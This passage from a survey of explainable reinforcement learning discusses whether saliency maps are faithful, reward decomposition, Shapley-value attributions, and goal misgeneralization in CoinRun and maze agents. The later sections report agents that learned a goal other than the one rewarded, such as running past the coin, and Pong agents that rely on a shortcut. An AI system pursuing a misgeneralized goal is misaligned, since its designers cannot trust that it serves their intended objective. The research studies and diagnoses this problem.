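Puri and colleagues gave forty chess players fifteen puzzles, either with no map or with a map from one of the three methods:

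| | No map | SARFA | Greydanus and colleagues | Iyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 57% | 72% | 41% | 25% |
| Average time (seconds) | 78 | 67 | 71 | 102 |

Players were worse at solving the puzzles with either of the two older kinds of map than with no map. The paper's text describes the maps of Iyer and colleagues as marginally better than none, but its table contradicts this. Strong players had also marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA's maps gave a marked piece a higher score than an unmarked one about 92% of the time.

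Both tests favour maps that highlight the pieces a good player would look at. A map could do that without reflecting how Stockfish chose the move, so the results are better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness. SARFA also perturbs one feature at a time, which Puri and colleagues warn may produce incorrect maps when features are correlated.

### Forty-six claims, three experiments

Saulières classes saliency maps as explanations of a single action, but researchers have often used them to describe whole strategies. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, looked at how well such descriptions were supported. They searched 90 papers that cited work on saliency for agents and found that 11 of them used the maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents' behaviour.

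All 46 treated the marked areas as what the agent was focusing on, and forty also explained the agent's behaviour. One of these explanations, about a submarine game, was that the agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could prove this wrong.

Only three claims came with further experimental evidence. In one case, researchers suspected that a Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they placed an extra pellet next to a path from its training. The agent passed the pellet without eating it.

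Atrey and colleagues recommend writing a claim about a saliency map in three parts: what is salient, what the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results. A researcher can then change the game in a way that should leave the learned concept intact, and check whether the map changes accordingly. The team used versions of Breakout and Amidar in which they could set the positions of objects directly, so the game itself could draw the altered screens, unlike a screen with a blurred patch. They tested one agent for each game, with maps based on derivatives, on blurring, and on hiding whole objects.

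In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall to get the ball behind it, and saliency maps highlight the area around the tunnel. Researchers had taken this to mean that agents aim at tunnels. If they do, the highlighted area should move with the tunnel. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. The pattern also didn't carry over when they mirrored the whole scene, including the ball and paddle.

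This counts against the idea that the agent has a general concept of a tunnel. The agent may still aim at tunnels where it usually digs them. The experiment can't rule that out because it measured how the maps changed, not where the agent sent the ball.

Amidar resembles Pac-Man, and its on-screen score was often as salient as the player's own character. One hypothesis was that the agent used the score to guide where it went next. Atrey and colleagues tested this by changing the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000.

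All four changes affected how many points the agent earned, usually because it died early, but the score's saliency stayed close to its original pattern. With the object-hiding maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. These correlations are weak, and the paper reports their significance inconsistently, with only one significant in the text but three in the appendix. The score does seem to have mattered to this agent, as the maps indicated, but the maps couldn't show how it mattered or which changes to it would do harm.

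**Enemies in Amidar.** Over 1,000 frames, the object-hiding maps showed no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency. Watching the maps had given the impression that enemies became more salient as they approached, as one would expect if the agent had learned to avoid them. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlations between distance and saliency were between −0.06 and 0.04.

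The paper reports no correlation for the blur-based maps either, but its appendix lists correlations of −0.19 to −0.32 during ordinary play, all highly significant and in the expected direction. So the observers had probably seen a real pattern. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation disappeared for four of the five and was weak for the fifth. Something else that varies with distance during play, such as the enemy's place on the board, may have produced the pattern.

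Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but can't explain it on their own. Two agents and two games are a small sample, but one counterexample is enough to show that a natural reading of a map can be wrong.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Pong is a simple video game in which each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that agents trained on Pong could be relying on the opponent's paddle to choose where to move.

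Delfosse and colleagues found this with an agent whose decision process people can read. It lists the objects on the screen, computes relations between them, such as distances, and then chooses an action with a decision tree. In one state, the tree based its decision on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, so their heights have a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers, which makes the paddle more reliable to follow.

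Ordinary neural agents have no decision tree to read, so Delfosse and colleagues tested them by changing the game. In one version, the opponent plays normally but is invisible. The agents averaged 16.4 in the original game, where 21 is a perfect win and a random player gets −20.7, but they did about as badly as a random player when the opponent was invisible.

Maps of these agents had marked the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a competent player. The maps correctly marked the opponent's paddle, but they didn't show that the agent couldn't play without it. An observer would naturally assume that the agent was watching the ball and also monitoring the opponent. When two features nearly always move together, perturbing each one separately doesn't show which of them the agent could do without.

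The agent never trained against an invisible opponent, so part of the collapse could come from the unfamiliar screen. To avoid this problem, a second version keeps the opponent visible but makes it stand still after it returns the ball. Its paddle then no longer follows the ball when the agent most needs to know where the ball is going. *HackAtari* (2024) describes how to make such versions by editing the memory cells that store the paddle's position. Delfosse and colleagues count the results on both versions as evidence against relying on the maps.

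Delfosse and colleagues easily corrected the readable agent by removing the opponent from its list of objects. The agent then played well whether or not the opponent was visible, which shows that an agent can play Pong well without seeing the other paddle.

Shortcuts of this kind seem to be common. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) took agents built with several algorithms and architectures and tested them on simplified versions of the Atari games used in training. The agents' scores fell sharply, whereas people coped with the simpler games.

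### Comparing the methods

Changing a game takes work, and someone has to think of the right change. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) instead used automatic tests to compare five methods on four games, with 1,000 states from each game.

One test replaces the network's learned parameters with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that reflects what the agent learned should change a great deal. The maps of Greydanus and colleagues changed relatively little when the output layer was randomized, although that layer influences the action most directly. Measuring only the chosen action, instead of all actions, largely fixed the problem, which supports Puri and colleagues' earlier criticism.

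The other test starts with a completely covered screen and uncovers it 84 pixels at a time, most salient first. If the map is faithful, the agent's output for its original action should recover quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. Huber and colleagues measured two outputs. One was the action value Q(s, a), which is high for every action in a good position. The other was the advantage,

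$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

which removes the value of the position and leaves what is specific to the action. They also covered the screen in two ways, with black and with random noise. These are the average areas for Ms. Pac-Man:

| Map | Action value, black | Advantage, black | Action value, noise | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (slides a square over the screen) | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
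| SARFA | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| RISE (covers many random areas) | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

With black covering, occlusion was best for the action value and SARFA for the advantage, as one would expect from how SARFA works. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at marked the on-screen score, though the other methods' maps regularly did. The score is a good clue to how well the game is going but is little help in deciding which way to move.

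When the test used noise to remove information, several of the methods did worse than a random map. Occlusion and SARFA had used black to make their maps. When Huber and colleagues remade the maps with grey squares for occlusion and noise for SARFA, both methods did much better on the noise test but fell to about the level of a random map on the test that used black. A map evidently shows how sensitive the agent is to one particular way of removing information. The results also varied a lot between states, and in Breakout a version of LIME did best on most measures.

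*XRL-Bench* (2024) has since combined environments, explanation methods and metrics for agents in one software platform, which makes such comparisons easier to repeat. The platform can't be used to determine which metric is right, and Huber and colleagues' results depended heavily on the choice of metric.

### Maps as a source of hypotheses

The maps can still be useful. Greydanus and colleagues used them to find out why some of their agents played Ms. Pac-Man badly. The maps suggested that the agents were following the corridors and ignoring the ghosts, so the researchers checked the reward and found that it included no direct penalty for being caught by a ghost. This check tested part of the explanation without relying on the maps. Greydanus and colleagues also suspected that their Pong agent had overfitted to its opponent, and the experiments of Delfosse and colleagues make that more plausible,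 although they used different agents.

Some researchers want measurements from the maps as well as ideas. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes systematically measuring how the marked areas change as an agent learns. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back through the network's layers to the pixels. It also describes an earlier study, from 2021, in which agents' maps increasingly resembled where people look when playing as the agents improved. Such measurements are less subjective than impressions from a video, but they inherit any fault in the underlying maps. The Pong agents' maps also looked sensible, so a map's resemblance to human gaze doesn't show that it is faithful.

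*A Differentiable Atari VCS* addresses the lack of a known right answer with a differentiable version of the Atari console. Researchers can apply explanation methods to this complex system and check the results, because they fully know how it works. A method that gives wrong answers about the console would be hard to trust on a neural network, but even an accurate one would still need testing on trained agents, since a network may compute its outputs quite differently.

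## Explaining an action by its expected consequences

Saliency maps show which parts of a screen affect an agent's action, but someone watching the agent often wants to know the action's purpose. This question rarely arises with classifiers, since a loan refusal isn't a step towards anything else. Agents usually act to reach a later outcome, so one way to explain an action is to describe its expected consequences and compare them with those of the alternatives.

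Many agents already compute a prediction of this kind, the action value. It explains little by itself because it combines all expected future rewards into one number. With a discount factor of 0.9, an action value of 8.1 could mean a certain reward of 10 on the third step, an immediate reward of 8.1, or an 81% chance of an immediate reward of 10. It could also be a much larger gain minus a penalty.

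### One action value for each kind of reward

Designers often build a reward by adding up several parts. The reward for an agent that plays the video game Dota 2, for example, combines more than ten quantities, such as kills, deaths and net worth. The agent normally receives only the total. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, instead give it each part separately and have it learn one action value for each kind of reward c. The total is then

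$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_c Q^{\pi}_c(s,a)$$

Suppose a robot can reach a goal worth 10 on the third step by a short route or on the fifth by a long one, and the short route passes a hazard. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Goal | Hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | 6.6 | −0.5 | 6.1 |
| Short route | 8.1 | −3.0 | 5.1 |
| Difference | −1.5 | +2.5 | +1.0 |

The robot takes the long route only because of the hazard. The short route is better for reaching the goal. Someone who saw only each route's total might have guessed that the long route led to a bigger prize.

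With ten kinds of reward, a table like this becomes hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues look for a minimal sufficient explanation. Let Δ_c be the chosen action's advantage over the alternative for reward c. The total disadvantage is

$$d=\sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0}|\Delta_c|$$

and the explanation is the smallest set of advantages that adds up to more than d. For the two routes, that set contains only the hazard, since 2.5 is more than 1.5.

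The method can leave out both advantages and disadvantages. Suppose one action is better than another by 4 on safety, 3 on battery use and 1 on speed, but worse by 5 on deliveries and 0.5 on noise. The disadvantages total 5.5. Safety alone doesn't outweigh them, but safety and battery use together total 7, so the method reports those two and omits speed. It also reports the fewest disadvantages needed to show why both advantages are necessary. Without battery use, safety's 4 would be less than the 5 for deliveries, so the method reports deliveries and omits noise.

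The separate values are only useful if the agent learns them correctly. After taking action a in state s, it receives a reward r_c of each kind and moves to state s′. It then adjusts each Q_c(s, a) towards

$$r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a')$$

The difficulty is choosing which next action a′ to assume. HRA, an earlier method built to speed up learning, calculates the value for each kind of reward as if the agent will next take the action that is best for that reward. This failed in a small grid with cliffs, gold and treasure. From the cell below the treasure, the agent could have gone up to collect it and end the episode. Instead, it pushed against a wall until time ran out, because its value for gold was calculated as if it would go for the gold next, and its value for treasure as if it would go for the treasure.

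Another method, SARSA, calculates the values using the next action the agent takes during training. But agents in training take some random actions to explore, so the values include accidents that the trained agent wouldn't have. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead use the same next action for every kind of reward, the one with the highest total value. They prove that the separate values then converge to the correct ones for the optimal policy if the agent stores its values in a table.

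In the grid, the learned values were almost exactly right, but the network was so simple that it amounted to a table. The more interesting test was Lunar Lander, a simulated landing with eight kinds of reward. Some of these were shaping rewards, which designers add to make learning easier, such as a reward for getting closer to the landing pad. The agent landed safely, but largely by following the shaping rewards. They made up almost all of the explanations near the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most.

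The decomposition also showed that HRA had learned large positive values for rewards that could only be negative, such as the penalty for high speed. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this bug to the optimiser, which produced small positive errors early in training that later updates amplified. The sum of the eight values might never have shown the problem. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends this way of debugging to actor-critic agents, which learn a policy and a value estimate together.

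For an agent that picks the action with the highest total, these explanations are faithful to the choice by construction, because they report the numbers the agent adds up and compares. Those numbers can still be inaccurate predictions, and the explanations don't show how the network computed them. The designer also has to separate the rewards before training begins.

### What people learn from reward bars

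*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward decomposition on 124 people with no training in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four quadrants of a map. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted the attack and then saw what the agent did. One group also saw bars for six kinds of reward, one saw saliency maps, one saw both, and one saw neither. At the end, all participants described how the agent made its decisions.

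Only the group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps wrote significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither. Participants who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, wrote better descriptions than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave weaker evidence of a benefit (p = 0.086).

The scoring probably favoured the bars a little. Participants earned a quarter of the basic marks for saying that the agent maximised its score, and the researchers had introduced the bars as predictions of the agent's future score.

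A better argument for the bars is that they helped eight people notice a flaw that nobody without them mentioned. The agent's values included heavy penalties for hitting friendly forts, even for actions that attacked enemies, although the trained agent seemed to hit friendly forts only when it had no alternative. Anderson and colleagues had trained it with SARSA, so the values still reflected random attacks during training, the distortion that Juozapaitis and colleagues warn about.

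The explanations didn't clearly help people predict what the agent would do. Accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group improved over the session. On three decisions, people who saw both kinds of explanation predicted worst and people who saw neither predicted best. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Some of them said they tried to take everything they had seen into account. On one of the three decisions, a participant who did this picked the wrong quadrant. People without explanations found the right one by simpler reasoning, such as that it held the enemy with the lowest health.

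### When the consequences arrive

Reward bars still add up the whole future for each kind of reward. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, split an action value by time instead. For a policy π, they define the expected outcome h steps after taking action a in state s as

$$O^{\pi}_h(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[o_h\mid s_0=s,\;a_0=a,\;\pi\bigr]$$

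The outcome o can be the reward, one kind of reward, or an event that counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an event, the expected outcome is simply its probability at that step. If o is the reward, adding up the outcomes with their discounts gives back the action value:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^h\,O^{\pi}_h(s,a)$$

The obvious way to estimate these outcomes is to run the agent many times and record what happens at each step. That provides plenty of data about the actions the agent chooses but little about the ones it rejects, and a comparison needs both. Ruggeri and colleagues therefore use fixed-horizon temporal-difference learning. Let Q_h(s, a) be the expected discounted total over the next h steps only, with Q_0 = 0. After any action a, chosen or exploratory, the method adjusts its estimate towards

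$$o+\gamma\,Q_{h-1}(s',a')$$

where a′ is the action that the policy would take in the next state s′. An estimate for five steps thus builds on one for four steps, which builds on one for three. Subtracting neighbouring totals then isolates a single step:

$$O^{\pi}_h(s,a)=\frac{Q_{h+1}(s,a)-Q_h(s,a)}{\gamma^h}$$

For example, with no discount, if a taxi has a 20% chance of having picked up its passenger within four steps and a 90% chance within five, the chance of a pickup on the fifth step is 70%. With a discount below 1, the division magnifies errors in distant steps.

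Ruggeri and colleagues tried this on a simulated taxi that has to collect a passenger and deliver them without running out of fuel. Each move uses one unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of failing because of traffic. They explained the same position with two different fuel levels:

| | 10 units of fuel | 9 units of fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Refuelling | possible, if there is early traffic | likely within steps 4–12 |
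| Pickup | most likely at steps 4–5 | from about step 18 |
| Drop-off | most likely at steps 9–11 | from about step 23 |

The policy evidently treats 10 units of fuel as enough for the trip and 9 as too few. An action value would show only that the position with less fuel was worth less. In another state, the explanations compared the best action, moving south, with moving east. Moving south led to a quick pickup and drop-off but carried a roughly 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6, while moving east led to the gas station first. An operator who saw this might well decide that the penalty for an empty tank was too small.

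These forecasts give a separate probability for each event at each step, so they don't show which events occur together. If refuelling and an early drop-off each have a 50% chance, the taxi might do both on half its trips and neither on the rest, or it might do exactly one of them on every trip.

Ruggeri and colleagues also compared the learned probabilities with exact ones, which they could calculate because the environment was so small. The mean squared errors were at most about 0.0006, and the researchers conclude that the explanations are reliable. But for actions that the policy chose, the largest errors averaged between 0.12 and 0.28 over ten training runs, depending on the event. For rejected actions, the largest errors reached 0.44 for a drop-off and 0.78 for an ordinary move. So explanations are occasionally badly wrong, and the worst ones tend to concern the rejected actions that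 contrastive explanations depend on.

The forecasts come from a second model that learns about the policy, so the agent itself may not compute anything similar. Whether a network plans ahead internally is a separate question. *Explaining An Agent's Future Beliefs Through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* describes a method more closely tied to the agent, in which retrained Atari agents produce their own breakdown of future rewards, with little effect on how well they play.

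### Three different Shapley values

Neither kind of decomposition shows which features of the state led to an action. To find out, researchers have applied SHAP software to agents that control traffic signals, drones and other systems. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, argue that much of this work was unclear about what it was explaining. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), they distinguish between explaining behaviour, predictions and outcomes. Each requires its own function v(C), which gives the value of the quantity being explained when only the features in C are known. The Shapley formula divides the change in this value among the features.

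For behaviour, v(C) is the probability that the agent takes a given action. If some features are hidden, the true state could be any state s′ that matches the known features s_C, so the method averages over those states according to how often the agent visits them:

$$\pi_C(a\mid s)=\sum_{s'}p^{\pi}(s'\mid s_C)\,\pi(a\mid s')$$

For predictions, v(C) is the same kind of average taken over the predicted state values. For outcomes, v(C) is the return the agent would get if it followed π_C in state s and its normal policy in every other state. Hiding a feature can then change the agent's action and therefore which states it reaches. In loan scoring, by contrast, hiding an applicant's income changes only the score.

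An example from the 2025 paper shows how much the three can differ. A self-driving car follows road signs that give a direction and a distance. At the first junction, the sign points right and shows 10 miles, though both turns lead to equally short routes. At the next junction, the sign points left and shows 2 miles, and turning right would take the car off the map. Each turn gives a reward of -1, and reaching the destination gives a reward of 10.

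| | Chosen turn | Return achieved | Return predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First junction, direction | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| First junction, distance | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second junction, direction | +0.25 | +2.5 | +0.25 |
| Second junction, distance | +0.25 | +2.5 | +0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign determines which way the car turns, but the car would do just as well without it, so the sign adds nothing to the return achieved. It lowers the predicted return because it shows that the car is still far away. At the second junction, a car that couldn't read the sign would have a 50% chance of leaving the map. Its expected return would be 4 instead of 9, and this difference is split between the two features.

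SHAP applied to an agent's value estimates gives only the last column, so it can miss features vital to good play. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a perfect player of noughts and crosses whose opponent also plays perfectly. Every game ends in a draw, so the predicted return is always the same and every square gets an attribution of zero. But when the opponent threatens to complete a line, the player loses unless it sees the two squares the opponent has marked, and the outcome attributions pick out those squares.

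Knowing more can also make an agent do worse. In a taxi game, Beechey and colleagues found that knowing the passenger's destination reduced the agent's performance before the pickup. If the agent knew the destination but not where the passenger was waiting, it was more likely to drive towards the destination with an empty taxi.

The averaging in these methods avoids impossible states. Treating the features as independent, as SHAP software typically does, could produce a sign that points right and shows 2 miles, and the car's response to a sign that doesn't exist would explain little. But averaging over matching states measures the information in a feature, which may be quite different from what the network uses. Suppose the car's software reads only the direction. The table wouldn't change, because on this trip the distance alone is enough to work out which junction the car has reached.

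The Pong agents in the experiments by Delfosse and colleagues would be a hard case for this approach. The ball and the opponent's paddle move together, so they would get similar credit whichever one the agent relied on. Replacing the paddle's height independently of the ball would probably expose a dependence on the paddle, but it would require screens that the agent never sees in normal play. Beechey and colleagues leave the choice to the user and say it's essential that the user understands the assumption.

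Computing any of these values exactly is slow. The largest example computed exactly is a small version of Minesweeper, with 16 squares and about 175,000 states. The outcome version is the slowest because it requires a new estimate of the agent's return for every set of hidden features. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is about estimating the values with less computation.

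### Choosing which moments to explain

An agent may take thousands of actions in one episode, and nobody will read an explanation of each. HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018, picks out moments to show people by ranking states by the gap between the best and the worst action value:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

For the self-driving car, the gap is 0 at the first junction, where both turns are worth 8, and 10 at the second, where turning left is worth 9 and turning right is worth −1. Both the ranking and the outcome attributions indicate that only the second junction matters.

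A single very bad action can widen the gap between the best and worst action values even when the decision is easy. If four actions are worth 9, 9, 9 and −5, the gap is 14, though three of the four are equally good. If they are worth 9, 3, 3 and 3, the gap is only 6, but only one action is best. Choosing at random would give an average value 3.5 below the best in the first state and 4.5 below it in the second, so the second state is more important by that measure.

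StateMask, which Cheng, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses random actions in this way. It trains a second network to either keep the agent's action at each step or replace it with a random one. The training rewards the network for replacing as many actions as possible while keeping the final return close to the original. The critical steps are those where the network keeps the agent's action. Another method, EDGE, described in a 2022 survey of explainable reinforcement learning, learns which steps contributed to the final reward and uses them to look for errors in the policy.

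HIGHLIGHTS takes little computation because it needs only the agent's action values, but errors in those values can make its list of important moments misleading. This could have happened with the agent in Anderson and colleagues' study, which had inflated penalties for hitting friendly forts. StateMask avoids this problem by measuring returns in the environment itself, though it needs a simulator in which random actions do no harm. Both methods look for moments when the choice of action greatly affects the return, so they would probably miss a bad habit that lowers the agent's reward slightly at every step.

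## Agents that learn the wrong goal: CoinRun

An agent can predict its rewards accurately, play well, and still have learned to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents play levels they haven't seen. The agent starts at the far left of a level and has to get past enemies and other obstacles. Its only reward is for collecting a coin at the far right. A program generates each level from a random seed, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few levels.

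### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 generated CoinRun levels for 200 million time steps (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then put it in random places the agent could reach. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

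The success rate can hide that an agent has learned the wrong goal, because an agent that ignores the coin will often bump into it on the way. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the moved coin in 59% of levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.5%, and the small difference could mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agent missed real coins less often than that estimate implied, so the coin may have influenced it somewhat.

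More varied training largely solves the problem in this game. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin much more reliably. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere. In the grid worlds of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), however, agents trained on randomised levels still learned wrong goals. Training that concentrates on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return was more robust.

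### Why training can't reveal the goal

Let R be a reward for collecting the coin and R′ a reward for reaching the end of the level. While the coin is always at the end, any run τ through a training level earns the same return under both:

$$G_R(\tau)=G_{R'}(\tau)$$

The agent could be pursuing either goal, and its behaviour on the training levels can't show which. Researchers who try to infer a reward from behaviour face the same ambiguity. Explaining the agent's actions by their expected consequences wouldn't help either, because there is only one kind of reward to forecast, and on those levels the forecast is the same for both goals.

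Classifiers can also learn shortcuts that stop working on new data, but then they just return wrong labels. Langosco and colleagues argue that a classifier's abilities are hard to separate from its goal. An agent's skill at getting past obstacles is easier to separate from its destination, and the skill can survive a change that makes the destination wrong. The Pong agents that relied on the opponent's paddle, by contrast, lost their skill. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal could be more dangerous than one that acts incompetently.

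To make the distinction precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path. One treats it as the path of an agent with some reward R, and the other as the path of a device d, a fixed rule with no goal:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here η is the prior probability of each reward or device. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns little reward on the new levels but its paths are, on average, more probable under the first explanation. In a small grid, the test assigned a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to paths that led to the goal's old position, and 7% to paths that wandered until they hit a memorised route. The researchers had scripted these paths, and the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, so for CoinRun they had to judge the agent's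 goal from its behaviour.

### The actor and the critic

Like the Atari agents in the saliency experiments, the CoinRun agent has an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the state value. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

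They then made the end wall permeable. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right, whereas an actor with the critic's goal would have stayed just before it. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall. A faithful explanation of the critic could therefore give a wrong idea of what the agent will do.

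### Finding objects in the network

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined a CoinRun agent before anyone had moved the coin. The agent's network has five convolutional layers, which detect patterns across an image, and no memory. It receives one 64 × 64 pixel image at a time, with the agent's speed drawn in one corner, and outputs a policy and a state value. Since the coin is the only reward, the state value V is roughly the probability of finishing the level.

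They looked for features in the third convolutional layer, where each of 32 channels has an activation for every position on a grid:

1. Take a few thousand frames from the agent's play and calculate how much each activation contributes to V.
2. Use non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a table of numbers as a sum of a few patterns, to find the main directions among the channels.
3. For each direction, collect the image patches that activate it most, and name it after what they show.
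4. Mark where each feature raises or lowers V in a given frame.

Step 1 uses the same kind of path as SPINRec, the explainer for recommenders, but inside the network. If A(x) is the layer's activations for frame x, and F computes V from them, the attributions are

$$A(x)\odot\int_0^1\nabla F\bigl(\alpha A(x)\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

They add up to the difference between V for this frame and V with all the layer's activations at zero.

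The resulting features included coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left. Coins usually raised the estimated chance of success and enemies lowered it. The features also helped explain the agent's mistakes. The agent fails about one level in 200, and in one case a moving enemy had briefly hidden a buzzsaw, so the agent jumped too far and hit it. An agent with a memory might have avoided the buzzsaw. In another case, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame because the network mistook a yellow-brown background shape next to a wall for a coin. Hilton and colleagues chose these cases by hand, so they don't show how many failures the features can explain.

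### Blinding the agent

Editing the network gave stronger evidence. If v is the direction for a feature, Hilton and colleagues removed it from the activations a before they reached the next layer:

$$a'=a-\frac{v\cdot a}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

They then ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels the agent failed because of each hazard.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
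|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit mainly affected the intended hazard. Blinding the agent to enemies moving left also caused more collisions with enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can change direction. The experiment shows that the agent uses these features to avoid hazards, which attribution alone could not establish.

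Removing the buzzsaw feature only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. It caused about 39% as many extra failures as making the buzzsaws invisible did. Repeating the edit raised this to at most about 50% without damaging the agent's other abilities, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues found readable features mainly in the third layer, which detects objects, and the game varies its levels by rearranging objects. They suggest that these two facts are connected. Their diversity hypothesis is that a network usually develops readable features at a given level of abstraction, such as that of whole objects, when, and only when, its training data varies enough at that level. A network trained on a few game levels can memorise them, perhaps by using irrelevant background details. With many game levels, it has to learn features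 that work in all of them, such as a detector for buzzsaws.

They tested this by training two networks on each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers then judged what share of each network's features were interpretable, meaning that they responded consistently to the same objects and affected the value estimate in a sensible way. These are the averages:

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
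|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of their training levels, so interpretable features were associated with handling new levels rather than with better play on familiar ones. But the judgements were subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 53% of the features interpretable and the other 9%. The judges could also sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis highly unproven.

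Even if it is correct, an agent with readable features can still learn the wrong goal. The agent that ran past the moved coin had also trained on 100,000 levels, whose layouts varied widely but always had the coin at the end.

### The agent that sometimes ignores cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze. An agent trained with the cheese always in the top right corner later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a related agent trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares.

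This agent doesn't always choose the corner. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The agent reached the cheese in 71% of them. Three distances, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82% accuracy, compared with 71% for always guessing that it would. Straight-line distance improved the prediction even after accounting for route length, as if seeing the cheese nearby attracted the agent.

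About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels were active at the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues found these channels by eye, then tested them with a form of activation patching. They replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze and checked whether the agent's most likely action at the fork changed. The action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent's choice mainly through their information about the cheese's position, though other information in them seems to matter a little.

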